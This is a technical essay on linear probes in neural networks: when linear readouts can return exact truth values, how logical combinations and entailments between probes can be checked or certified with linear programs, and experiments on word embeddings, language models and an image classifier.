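Fitting a separate probe for every conjunction soon becomes impractical, because ten properties already have 45 pairwise conjunctions and 120 three-way ones. If the ten readouts were exact, returning 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, the conjunctions would need no further probes. When r and s are the outputs of exact readouts for properties A and B, arithmetic on r and s gives the truth value of any logical combination of A and B.

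| Combination | Formula |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − r |
| A and B | r·s |
| A or B | r + s − r·s |
| A xor B | r + s − 2·r·s |
| if A then B | 1 − r + r·s |

Each result is again 1 or 0, so it can serve directly as an input to the next formula, and errors can't build up however long the formula gets.

Multiplying the scores of ordinary probes doesn't reliably give the truth value of a conjunction. If two probes each return −3, a clear no, the product is 9, which would count as a yes. Readouts close to 1 and 0 work better, but only in short formulas. When ten properties all hold and each readout returns 0.9, the product is about 0.35, which is closer to 0 than to 1. Applying a threshold to each score before multiplying solves the problem, but the threshold is a non-linear step added after the linear readout.

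### Truth values as vectors

*A vector logic for extensional formal semantics* (2024) represents true and false as two fixed vectors and each logical connective as a fixed matrix. Other vectors in the same space may not correspond to any truth value, so applying the matrices to them may produce results with no logical meaning.

True is the vector (1, 0) and false is (0, 1), so negation swaps the two entries. For a conjunction, we multiply each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second. The product of the two first entries is the first entry of the result, and the other three products add up to the second. *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (Quigley, 2026) works out when linear readouts can supply these vectors.

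### The rank criterion

A finite list contains V entities, such as people or words, each with a vector of d numbers. These vectors are the columns of the matrix H. The truth matrix T has one row for each property and one column for each entity. An entry is 1 if the entity has the property and 0 if it doesn't.

We leave out the constant b for now. A readout with weights w gives each entity a number, and these numbers form the row wH, which is a weighted sum of the rows of H. A matrix's row space is the set of all weighted sums of its rows. A readout can therefore return A's truth values only if A's row of T lies in the row space of H.

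The second entry of each truth vector, 1 minus the truth value, also needs a set of weights. The two entries always add up to 1, so adding the two sets of weights gives a readout that returns 1 for every entity. The row space of H must therefore also contain the all-ones row. Quigley proves that these conditions are also sufficient, so every property in T has an exact readout if and only if the row space of H contains all the rows of T and the all-ones row.

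The criterion has an equivalent version that is easier to picture. Every linear dependence among the vectors must also hold among the truth values. Suppose that

c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … + c_V h_V = 0

for some coefficients c. Applying A's exact readout to both sides replaces each vector with its truth value, so the truth values with the same coefficients must also add up to 0. Applying the all-ones readout shows that the coefficients themselves must add up to 0. The converse is standard linear algebra, since a row lies in the row space of H whenever it gives 0 on every such list of coefficients.

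Allowing a readout to include a constant b has the same effect as adding a row of ones to the matrix of vectors, so only linear dependences whose coefficients add up to 0 constrain the truth values. For example, if one entity's vector lies halfway between two others, its truth value must be the average of theirs for an exact readout to exist. That average is 0 or 1 only if the two truth values agree, so either all three entities have the property or none does.

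If a linear dependence holds among the vectors but fails among their truth values, it proves that no exact readout exists. Anyone can check this by adding up the vectors and the truth values with the same coefficients. The convex-hull test detects a special case of this failure. If the hulls of the positive and negative cases meet, a weighted average of positive vectors minus a weighted average of negative vectors is 0, but the same combination of truth values is 1. Separability rules out only failures of this form, so it does not guarantee an exact readout, which requires that no dependence fail.

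The criterion also gives the minimum number of dimensions. The rank of a matrix is the number of rows left after we drop, one at a time, any row that is a weighted sum of the others. Exact readouts of every property in T need at least as many dimensions as the rank of T with the all-ones row added, or one fewer if readouts have a constant. We can reach this minimum by using the remaining rows as coordinates, which makes each vector little more than a list of truth values. For example, ten yes-or-no features across all 1,024 combinations need 11 dimensions, or 10 with a constant. If T contains every possible property of the V entities, readouts without a constant need V dimensions, and the vectors must be linearly independent.

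A relation between two entities can need far more dimensions than a property. Quigley reads relations with a bilinear readout, which is a weighted sum of products of one entry from each vector. For V people of different heights, exact readouts of "is taller than" and "is the same person as" each need V dimensions. With a threshold, "is taller than" needs only one number per person, because we can subtract one height from the other and check the sign.

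### Four people and two properties

Quigley illustrates the criterion with four entities, which we can think of as people who may or may not write and may or may not be published.

| | A: writes | B: published | A and B | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The truth rows for A and B and the all-ones row are independent, so the rank is 3. Three dimensions are enough, or two with a constant, in which case the four people can sit at the corners of the unit square. Four vectors in three dimensions always have a linear dependence. The only one that also holds for A, B and the ones, up to scaling, has the coefficients (1, −1, −1, 1):

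h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄ = 0

The four vectors therefore form a parallelogram, so the step from an unpublished person to a published one is the same vector whether or not the person writes. This corresponds to the δ = 0 case in the XOR experiment on LLaMA-2-13B.

With these coefficients, the weighted sum of the truth values is 1 − 1 = 0 for both A and B, but 1 for "A and B". A and B therefore pass the test, but "A and B" fails it, so no linear readout can return its exact truth values, with or without a constant. The threshold x1 + x2 > 1.5 still separates its true and false cases perfectly on the square.

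The product of the two exact readouts, (w_A·h)(w_B·h), gives the conjunction, since it is 1 for person 1 and 0 for the other three. It isn't a linear readout of h, because it contains products of h's entries, but a probe given all those products as input could compute it as a weighted sum. Quigley proves that the same method evaluates every formula made from "and", "or" and "not", provided that the basic properties have exact readouts. It is an open question whether attention and multilayer perceptrons can carry out the necessary multiplications. For truth values, the single ReLU neuron that computes the conjunction of two 0-or-1 inputs could replace the multiplication.

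We can also count the entities that have both properties by summing r·s over all entities. This sum equals w_A·(HHᵀ)·w_B. The matrix HHᵀ is the same for every pair of properties, so once we have computed it, we can evaluate a sentence like "at least three writers are published" from the weights alone.

A linear readout by itself can return exact truth values for very few logical combinations of features. If every combination of values of m features occurs and each vector lists those values, the only properties with exact readouts are the features themselves, their negations and the two constant properties ("always yes" and "always no").

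| Features | Boolean functions | Separable | With an exact readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 8 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 10 |

### Measuring the distance from an exact readout

A threshold can separate true from false even when no linear readout returns the exact truth values. Quigley places four entities at the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line and gives them the truth values 0, 0, 1 and 1. A threshold at 2.5 separates the 0s from the 1s. But 2 lies halfway between 1 and 3, so a linear readout that is exact at 1 and 3 must return 0.5 at 2, where the truth value is 0. The best-fitting linear readout returns −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1.

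To measure how far a property is from having an exact readout, Quigley fits a readout to the truth values of all entities by least squares, then divides the length of its error vector by that of the best constant prediction. The resulting defect is 0 for an exact readout and 1 if the vectors do no better than the constant. Its square is the share of variance that the readout leaves unexplained.

The defect is 0.45 for the four points on the line and 0.58 for "A and B" on the corners of the square, although both are perfectly separable. It is 1 for XOR.

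### GloVe and word2vec

GloVe and word2vec are two classic sets of static word embeddings. Each gives every word a fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in text. For example, "bank" has the same vector in every sentence. Quigley tested versions with 300 numbers per word. Activations in a current language model depend on context, so the results below don't automatically apply to them.

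The properties came from the McRae norms and WordNet. The McRae norms are lists of features that volunteers wrote down for everyday concepts. Quigley counted a feature as true of a concept only if at least five people had named it, so a true feature that fewer people mentioned was counted as false. WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, supplied categories such as "city" and "district".

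| Properties and vectors | Words | Properties | Rank with all-ones row | Median defect | Expected defect of random vectors | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, GloVe | 532 | 76 | 77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| McRae, word2vec | 531 | 76 | 77 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| WordNet, GloVe | 6,271 | 171 | 166 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| WordNet, word2vec | 5,257 | 143 | 139 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

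All four ranks are well below 300, so vectors of this size could support exact readouts of every property, but no property had one in either embedding. The smallest defect of any property was 0.25. Apart from constants, no weighted sum of the properties had an exact readout.

The defects on the McRae features are lower in large part because there are so few words. Fitting 300 weights to about 530 words brings the defect down to 0.66 even when the vectors are random. On words left out of the fitting, the median error was 0.85 to 0.93 in all four tests, compared with 1 for a constant prediction.

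An AUROC of 0.95 is consistent with a defect of 0.89, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while the defect also depends on how common the property is. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and the AUROC is 0.95. The defect is 0.65 if half the words have the property and 0.97 if one in a hundred does, because in the second case the best least-squares readout returns a small number for nearly every word. The WordNet categories had between 30 and 500 members among more than 5,000 words.

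Quigley also tested directly whether a hyperplane separates each property. All the McRae features were separable, but random vectors separated them too, as expected from Cover's count for so few words in 300 dimensions. The WordNet categories are more informative. GloVe separated 159 of 171, compared with 87 for random vectors, and word2vec separated 136 of 143, compared with 80. The trained embeddings separated every category with up to 100 members, while random vectors separated none with more than 63.

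Separability and small errors don't always go together. "Urban area" was linearly separable in both embeddings, despite defects of 0.68 and 0.54. "District" and "administrative district" had the lowest held-out errors of all categories in GloVe, but neither was linearly separable.

Some of the held-out error comes from scores that are in the right order but on the wrong scale. Passing the scores through a fitted increasing function lowered the median error to between 0.77 and 0.86. For the McRae feature "musical instrument", which applied to eighteen concepts, it lowered the error to 0.16 in GloVe and 0.05 in word2vec, so thresholding the score nearly recovers this property. Few other features had errors nearly as low. Colours, sizes and abstract WordNet categories such as "idea" and "information" were among the hardest to predict.

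### Training vectors to be exact

Quigley then trained new vectors on a mixture of two goals: linear readouts should return the truth values, and a linear map should recover the original embedding. When training used only the first goal, the readouts were exact up to rounding error at every tested size that met the theoretical minimum. The smallest such sizes were 80 dimensions for the McRae features, 200 for WordNet with GloVe and 160 for WordNet with word2vec. Just below the minimum, the readouts for most properties were still nearly exact. WordNet with GloVe needs 165 dimensions, and with 160 about 95% of its categories had a defect below 0.05.

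Making the readout exact removes some of the information in the original embedding. With 300 dimensions, the closest vectors to the originals that satisfy the criterion keep 98–99% of the variance for the McRae features and 80–83% for WordNet. WordNet loses more because its categories fix 139 or 166 of the 300 dimensions. In practice, training on the mixed goal for forty rounds brought every McRae feature below a defect of 0.05, with about the same loss of variance. It did the same for three quarters of the WordNet categories, while keeping 87% of the variance for GloVe and 83% for word2vec.

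The training used the truth values of every word, so these figures don't show that exact readouts would work for new words. Exact vectors were already known to exist, since a list of truth values is itself one. The experiment shows what exactness requires and rules out a lack of dimensions as the reason GloVe and word2vec fail. Nobody has shown that training on text alone can produce exact vectors, and Quigley expects that word co-occurrence isn't enough.

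### Parallelograms without exact readouts

Word embeddings are known for approximate parallelograms, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. The four-person example can't explain them, because it forces a parallelogram only on vectors with exact readouts. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from how often words occur together. In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Vectors built from the logarithms are then a constant vector plus one fixed direction for each attribute, so the parallelograms are exact.

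If every attribute affects the counts, each one would also have an exact linear readout in this model, but the conjunction of two independent attributes would not. Vectors built from the same counts without logarithms can contain further directions that encode products of attributes. A linear readout of a conjunction needs these directions, but they disrupt the analogies, and Korchinski and colleagues got more analogies right with logarithms on Wikipedia text.

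Some of this geometry carries over to language models. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent features such as "is an animal" as vectors. Ideally, the inner product with the "animal" vector would separate animals from everything else, and the "bird" vector would be the "animal" vector plus a component at right angles to it. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, argue that real vectors come close to this arrangement merely because related words occur together more often. Their theory predicts that the main directions of variation in a hierarchy of concepts separate broad categories before narrow ones, for instance plants from animals before birds from fish. They found this order in word2vec and in the vectors that the language model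 Gemma 2B uses to score next tokens. These vectors are also fixed, one per token, so the finding doesn't extend Quigley's test to activations.

### When negation is a change of sign

It is tempting to code true as 1 and false as −1, so that negation just reverses a vector. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, prove that this clashes with a natural way to represent conjunction. They give each statement p a vector φ(p) and make three assumptions:

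- Negation changes the sign, so φ(not p) = −φ(p).
- A bilinear function F gives the vector of every conjunction, so F(φ(p), φ(q)) = φ(p and q). Bilinear means linear in each argument separately, as multiplication is.
- Conjunction is idempotent, meaning that "p and p" has the same vector as p.

Now let u = φ(p). Idempotence gives F(u, u) = u. The vector of "not p" is −u, and "not p and not p" is the same as "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u. But F is bilinear, so the two minus signs cancel:

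F(−u, −u) = (−1)(−1)·F(u, u) = u

Therefore u = −u, so u = 0. Every conjunction also gets the zero vector, because F(0, v) = 0.

The second assumption follows from a requirement much like the rank criterion. Whenever a weighted sum of statement vectors is 0, it must stay 0 after we replace each statement p with "p and q". Chang and colleagues state idempotence for all vectors in the space, but the proof needs it only for vectors that represent statements. If it held for all vectors, F could not be bilinear, even without negation, because bilinearity would make F(2u, 2u) equal to 4F(u, u) = 4u, while idempotence requires 2u.

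Negation that only roughly reverses the vector doesn't necessarily avoid the clash. Suppose φ(not p) differs from −φ(p) by at most a fraction ε of its length, and F never returns a vector longer than M times the product of its inputs' lengths. For vectors of length 1, the same calculation gives

2 ≤ ε(1 + 2M + Mε)

For M = 1, ε must be at least 0.56. If F can amplify its inputs tenfold, ε can be about 0.09.

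The vectors in this theorem are gradients, not activations. The vector φ(p) lists how the model's score for p would change with each parameter, and a small parameter update changes the score by the inner product of φ(p) and the update. The sign assumption therefore means that any such update that raises the score of p lowers the score of "not p" by the same amount. The theorem limits what small updates can guarantee, not what a probe can read from a fixed model. It applies, for example, when someone edits a fact in a model and expects the fact's logical consequences to change too.

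The sign assumption fails by a wide margin in real models. Chang and colleagues used 410 pairs of prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not". For both prompts in a pair, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the first prompt's correct answer. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.85 in Qwen3-4B, 0.86 in Qwen3-30B and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B, where −1 would mean opposite gradients. Much of the similarity probably arises because both prompts are scored on the same word after nearly the same text. An update that makes "Paris" more likely in the first prompt still tends to make it more likely in the second. Since the models don't satisfy the theorem's first assumption, the theorem can't by itself explain why edits to them fail to spread to logical consequences.

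Quigley's encoding keeps conjunction bilinear and idempotent without assuming that false is the negative of true. True is (1, 0), false is (0, 1), and negation swaps the entries. If truth values are single numbers and conjunction is multiplication, coding false as 0 keeps "false and false" false, since 0·0 = 0, while coding it as −1 makes the result true, since (−1)·(−1) = 1. A readout s that returns 1 and −1 can be converted to the 0/1 coding by computing (1 + s)/2. The added constant has the same role as the all-ones row in the rank criterion, and a linear probe already includes a constant, its bias b.

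## How to check that one property entails another

Suppose one probe detects text about dogs and another detects text about mammals. To prove with these probes that "dog" entails "mammal" on a domain, we have to show that whenever the dog probe is positive on an activation in the domain, the mammal probe is too. Each probe is positive on a half-space, so we have to show that the part of the dog half-space in the domain lies inside the mammal half-space.

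Researchers also use the word "entailment" for two other tasks. One is to predict from the activations for a pair of sentences whether the first entails the second. The other is to test whether a truth probe classifies several sentences consistently, for example by not labeling both a statement and its negation as true. Success at either task doesn't show that one region lies inside another.

### Probes for entailment labels

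A bachelor's thesis by Ramos Fernandez (2026), *Probing cross-lingual differences in how LLMs represent Natural Language Inference*, illustrates the label-reading task. It uses 9,840 sentence pairs from the SICK dataset, each labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For instance, "A woman is wearing an Egyptian hat on her head" entails "A woman is wearing an Egyptian headdress". Ramos Fernandez fitted a logistic regression to the activations at every layer of two language models: Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose training data is almost entirely English, and Tiny Aya Global, which is multilingual.

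In the middle and later layers, the probes predicted the labels much better than they predicted the random labels of a control task. This was true in English, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, even though Olmo's written answers were very poor in Japanese.

Word overlap could explain part of this result. In the English pairs, the two sentences share on average 61% of their words for entailment, 66% for contradiction and 36% for neutral. A probe that detects overlap can therefore pick out most neutral pairs without detecting any inference. The control task doesn't rule this out, because overlap doesn't help predict random labels. Villuri and colleagues' logic task is better evidence that a probe can read whether a conclusion follows, because some of its invalid conclusions contain exactly the same words as valid ones.

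Even a perfect label probe only classifies one sentence pair at a time. It might output "entailment" for a sentence about a dog and a sentence about a mammal, but that output is a prediction about the pair. It doesn't prove anything about how the dog probe and the mammal probe behave on other activations.

### Why two directions are never nested everywhere

Let r_A(h) = w_A·h + b_A be the readout for A and r_B(h) = w_B·h + b_B the readout for B, where w_A and w_B are nonzero. From here on, a readout of exactly 0 counts as a yes, because the check below uses linear programs, whose constraints allow "at least" but not "more than".

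If activations can lie anywhere in space, A's half-space lies inside B's only if their weight vectors point in the same direction (w_B = c·w_A for some positive c) and b_B ≥ c·b_A.

To prove this, suppose first that the weight vectors lie along different lines. Take the part of w_B at right angles to w_A, reverse it and call it v:

v = (w_A·w_B/|w_A|²)·w_A − w_B

Moving along v from any activation that gets a yes for A leaves A's readout unchanged, because v is at right angles to w_A. B's readout falls by a fixed amount with every step, so it eventually becomes negative while A's answer is still yes. If the weight vectors point in opposite directions, moving along w_A raises A's readout and lowers B's, so B's eventually becomes negative here too.

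That leaves the case where w_B = c·w_A with c positive. Then

r_B(h) = c·r_A(h) + (b_B − c·b_A)

At activations where r_A is 0, r_B equals the term in brackets, so the inclusion requires that term to be at least 0. Conversely, if the term is at least 0, then r_B is at least 0 wherever r_A is, and the inclusion holds.

Two probes fitted to different properties will practically never have exactly parallel weights, so their outputs can't certify an entailment unless we restrict the domain. A small angle between the weights only moves the counterexample further away. With unit-length weights 1° apart, B's readout falls by about 0.017 per unit of distance along v, the direction that leaves A's readout unchanged, so a margin of 1 disappears after about 57 units. On a domain narrower than that, the entailment may still hold.

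A conjunction of several probes can entail a probe with a different direction over the whole space. For example, x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5 together entail x1 + x2 ≥ 1, because

x1 + x2 − 1 = (x1 − 0.5) + (x2 − 0.5)

and neither bracket is negative. In general, B's weights have to be a sum of the other probes' weights, each multiplied by a number that is at least 0. A few independently fitted probes with thousands of weights each are very unlikely to satisfy this exactly.

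### The check on a polytope

Suppose that the domain is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, such as the unit square. We can describe it by linear conditions gᵢ(h) ≥ 0. For the square, these are x1 ≥ 0, 1 − x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and 1 − x2 ≥ 0. To test whether A entails B, we ask a solver to

minimise r_B(h), subject to r_A(h) ≥ 0 and every gᵢ(h) ≥ 0

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. If the minimum is negative, A does not entail B on the polytope, and the activation at the minimum is a counterexample. Anyone can confirm the counterexample by computing its two readouts and checking that it satisfies the domain's conditions.

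If the minimum is at least 0, A entails B. The solver can also return multipliers u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, all at least 0, and a remainder m, which equals the minimum, such that

r_B(h) = u₀·r_A(h) + u₁·g₁(h) + … + uₙ·gₙ(h) + m

for every h. When h is in the domain and gets a yes for A, no term on the right is negative, so r_B(h) isn't either. The multipliers are therefore a certificate. To check it, we expand the right side and compare the coefficients with those of r_B.

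Such multipliers exist because of Farkas's lemma, which states, informally, that a system of linear conditions either has a solution or can be combined into an obvious contradiction. *Knowledge-Based Support Vector Machine Classifiers* (Fung, Mangasarian and Shavlik, 2002) proves the version needed here: a non-empty region with flat sides lies in a half-space exactly when suitable multipliers exist. The non-empty condition also matters in practice. If A never holds in the domain, A entails every property there, so a useful first check is whether some activation in the domain gets a yes for A.

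On the unit square, let A be x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 and B be x1 ≥ 0.5. The certificate is

x1 − 0.5 = (x1 + x2 − 1.5) + (1 − x2)

The multipliers are 1 for A's readout, 1 for the condition x2 ≤ 1, and 0 for the other sides of the square. The smallest possible x1 is 0.5, at the point (0.5, 1). By symmetry, A also entails x2 ≥ 0.5, which is why a threshold of 1.5 made the sum a sound probe for the conjunction.

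Now let x2 go up to 1.2. The point (0.3, 1.2) satisfies A, so the minimum of x1 falls to 0.3 and the certificate is lost. The best available identity is

x1 − 0.5 = (x1 + x2 − 1.5) + (1.2 − x2) − 0.2

where the remainder is −0.2. The multipliers show what went wrong and how to fix it. Only the upper limit on x2 has changed, and its multiplier is 1, so raising the limit by 0.2 lowers the minimum by 0.2. Raising A's threshold from 1.5 to 1.7 restores the entailment. Extending the square downwards or to the right would have done no harm, because those sides have a multiplier of 0.

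### A certificate with a single number

We can shorten the certificate to one multiplier. For any λ that is at least 0, an activation with r_A(h) ≥ 0 satisfies

r_B(h) ≥ r_B(h) − λ·r_A(h)

The right side is also a linear readout, with weights w_B − λ·w_A. If it is never negative on the domain, A entails B. In the example on the square, λ = 1 gives 1 − x2, which is never negative there.

When the domain is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each entry of the activation, this check takes one pass through the entries. To find the smallest value of the combined readout, we multiply each weight by its entry's lower limit if the weight is positive and by the upper limit if it is negative, then add the results. With 4,096 entries, this takes 4,096 multiplications and a sum. If a solver returns a slightly inaccurate λ, the bound gets slightly weaker but remains valid.

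That matters because solvers make mistakes. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) gives programming bugs and rounding errors as the two main reasons to require a proof that a separate program can check. In a toy example from the paper, the multipliers combine a network's equations into a sum that must equal 0, but the limits on the variables keep that sum at −2 or below, so no input can produce the output in question.

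Entailment is harder to verify if A's probe reads one layer and B's probe reads a later one, because the domain must then describe the computation in between. A verifier may have to treat positive and negative inputs to a ReLU neuron as separate cases, then split again for the next neuron. This produces a tree with a separate set of multipliers at the end of each branch. The tree is still simple to check, and according to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the check fails with a warning if rounding errors led the verifier to a wrong conclusion.

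But the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Isac and colleagues shrank such proofs by an average of 37–82%, depending on the benchmark, by removing intermediate results that the final proof didn't need. If both probes read the same activation, no splitting is needed.

### Building an entailment into a classifier

Fung and colleagues used multipliers to train classifiers rather than to check finished ones. Someone who knows a rule, such as "every case in this region is positive", can require the fitted probe to satisfy it. Solving one linear program then gives both the probe's weights and the rule's multipliers.

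One test of this method was predicting whether breast cancer returns within 60 months. Doctors supplied two rules. The cancer recurs if at least 5 lymph nodes are affected and the tumour is at least 4 cm across, and it doesn't recur if no lymph node is affected and the tumour is at most 1.9 cm. The recurrence rule sets no upper limit on node count or tumour size, so the certificate requires both of the classifier's weights to be at least 0. If either weight were negative, a large enough node count or tumour would reverse the prediction.

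The rules covered only 32 of 110 patients and were correct for 22 of them. A linear classifier built from the rules alone was correct 66.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for a standard classifier trained on patient data. In a second test, on recognising a type of DNA sequence, adding 14 rules to the training data reduced the errors from 9 to 5 out of 106.

Their final method penalizes the classifier for breaking rules instead of forbidding it, because there may be no linear classifier that satisfies all of them. Only a rule with no remaining violation has a certificate. The same method could train a mammal probe that, within a chosen box, provably outputs yes wherever an existing dog probe does. This would guarantee that the two probes are consistent in this way, but not that either is right about dogs or mammals.

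### Where the domain comes from

The easiest way to get a box to use as the domain is to record each entry's smallest and largest values over a dataset. A new input can produce values outside this box, so we can compare each entry with its limits while the network runs and withhold the guarantee if any entry is outside them.

Network verifiers can produce a domain with a stronger guarantee. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how a verifier starts from a set of inputs, such as all slightly altered versions of one image, and encloses the possible outputs of each layer in turn. A linear layer maps a polytope exactly to another polytope. For a non-linear layer, the verifier uses a linear approximation and adds an interval wide enough to cover its error. The final region contains every activation those inputs can produce, and usually many they can't.

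The extra activations never make a certificate wrong, but they can prevent us from finding one. In high dimensions, this is a severe problem for boxes. Suppose an activation has 4,096 entries between −1 and 1, and the probes for A and B have weight vectors of length 1 with normally distributed entries and a cosine similarity of 0.9. If B's threshold is 0, A entails B on this box only if A's threshold is at least about 22. For activations drawn uniformly from the box, A's readout has a standard deviation of 0.58, so almost none would reach 22.

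Counterexamples exist at lower thresholds because a corner of the box can combine extreme values of thousands of entries in a way that violates the entailment. Replacing the box with all activations of a typical length (37 here) lowers the required threshold only to 16. A useful domain has to reflect how entries vary together. Limiting one quantity, the readout r_B − λ·r_A, is enough, but a limit taken from a dataset is again only evidence about new inputs.

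### Proving concept rules for an image classifier

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of check to a trained ResNet18, an image classifier that they used to sort pictures into ten classes. They wanted to prove rules such as "if the network classifies an image as a truck, then the concept 'metallic' is stronger than the concept 'ears'". A network that breaks this rule may be relying on irrelevant features, even when it classifies the image correctly.

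They measured concepts with CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same vector space. To get a direction for "metallic", they averaged CLIP's vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They then fitted a linear map plus a constant from ResNet18's final activations to CLIP's vectors for the same images. One concept is stronger than another in an image if the image's mapped activation has a higher cosine similarity with the first concept's direction than with the second's.

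Comparing the cosine similarities of two concepts to the same activation reduces to a single linear readout of ResNet18's activation. Cosine similarity itself isn't linear, because it divides by the activation's length, but that length is the same on both sides and cancels. So "metallic is stronger than ears" is a half-space. ResNet18 picks the class with the highest linear score, so "the network outputs truck" is an intersection of nine half-spaces, one for each other class. The rule holds exactly when the part of this intersection within the chosen domain lies inside the half-space for the concepts.

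They tested only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images. For each, a solver searched for the largest violation within a box, which took at most a few seconds. They built the boxes from the lowest and highest value of each of the 512 entries, in three ways:

| Images used to build the boxes | Boxes for trucks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All images that the network classified as trucks | 1 | largest violations |
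| Only those it classified correctly | 1 | smaller violations |
| Groups of images with similar patterns of neuron activity | 11 | smallest violations overall, with different rules holding in different boxes |

Mangal and colleagues conclude that proofs are possible for large networks, but the rules hold only in small regions. Two of the eleven truck boxes had no violation of any rule, but each contained only one activation, so the proof showed no more than testing that activation would have. They attributed many of the violations in the larger boxes to points that don't correspond to realistic images.

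Their proofs also assume that the concept readouts measure the concepts they are named after. Mangal and colleagues state this assumption and support it with statistics. On test images of trucks, the expected comparisons usually held, except for those involving the concept "text". The linear map from ResNet18 to CLIP explained 79% of the variance in CLIP's vectors, so a mapped activation can differ from CLIP's own vector for the same image. In one case, CLIP correctly recognised a plane, but classified the activation mapped from ResNet18 as a ship.

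Comparing concepts is also weaker than detecting them. "Wheels are stronger than ears" can hold for an image with neither wheels nor ears if its vector lies closer to the direction for wheels. A proof of the rule would therefore not show that the network detects wheels whenever it outputs "truck".

### Later work tests more than it proves

Several of the same researchers have since used the concept comparisons for debugging and monitoring. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) recorded which of 324 comparisons hold for an image and matched that pattern against the patterns for correctly and incorrectly classified images. This detected errors with about 80% accuracy, both for ordinary mistakes and for images altered to fool the network. The researchers describe it as complementary to the earlier attempt at formal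 proof.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) outlines a larger system for vehicles such as an experimental NASA rover. A language model would turn a written requirement into a logical formula, and a monitor would check the formula against camera images. In the paper's example, "the rover has reached the cone" counts as true when the CLIP similarity between image and caption exceeds 0.4. The logic that combines these results is exact, but each result still depends on a fitted threshold.

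In their position paper *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) object to using CLIP because it may not distinguish visually similar concepts, such as a circle and an octagon. They also point out that simple visual concepts may be easier to read from early layers than from the single late layer that Mangal and colleagues used. They would instead fit a linear probe for each concept at a suitable layer and treat the probe's half-space as the concept.

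An algorithm can search for counterexamples to a rule. For the rule "if a sign is red and octagonal, it is a stop sign", it would make small changes to an image until the probes output "red" and "octagonal" but the network no longer outputs "stop sign". Such an image disproves the rule for that network and those probes. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the rule, unlike a linear program that has covered the whole region. However, the search can handle probes at different layers without splitting the network into cases.

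### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry in which some entailments hold automatically. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "hunts", has a direction and a threshold, which together define a half-space. A concept is the intersection of its attributes' half-spaces. If "bird of prey" requires flying and hunting, its region lies inside the half-space for "can fly", because adding a condition cannot enlarge an intersection.

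This inclusion holds over the whole space. Its certificate is trivial, with a multiplier of 1 for the shared attribute and 0 for the other. The inclusion follows from the list of attributes alone, so it would hold for any directions, including random ones. The model affects only whether the half-spaces contain the right things, for example whether the vector for "eagle" falls in the region for flying and hunting.

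Xiong tested this on five sets of concepts from WordNet. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o listed relevant attributes and labelled which concepts have them. Xiong computed a Fisher direction for each attribute from the last-layer activations of three language models, and put the threshold halfway between the average readouts for concepts with and without the attribute. The results for LLaMA-3.1-8B are typical. F1 combines precision and recall. Random directions scored about 50% or less.

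| Dataset | Concepts | Attributes | F1 for attributes | F1 for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1% | 75.4% |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0% | 69.6% |

The fourth column measures how well the half-spaces reproduce GPT-4o's labels, so errors in those labels also affect it. The last column measures how well a score predicts relations in WordNet's hierarchy, for example that a dog is an animal. A simpler method based on class averages reached between 56% and 67% on the same task. The model's activations clearly contain information about the hierarchy, but a score with an F1 of 77% makes far too many errors to guarantee that one property entails another.

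### Why a graded score is not a certificate

Xiong's inclusion score is a graded measure of how far concept A falls under concept B. Let π_A(m) be the average readout of A's activations for attribute m, after scaling the whole list of readouts to length 1, and define π_B(m) in the same way. The score is

Σ φ(π_B(m))·σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over all attributes, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ). It is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, and attributes that are prominent in B get more weight.

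The scaling keeps each π_A(m) between −1 and 1, so σ and the score both lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The score can't reach 1 even when A and B are the same concept, so no score means that inclusion is certain.

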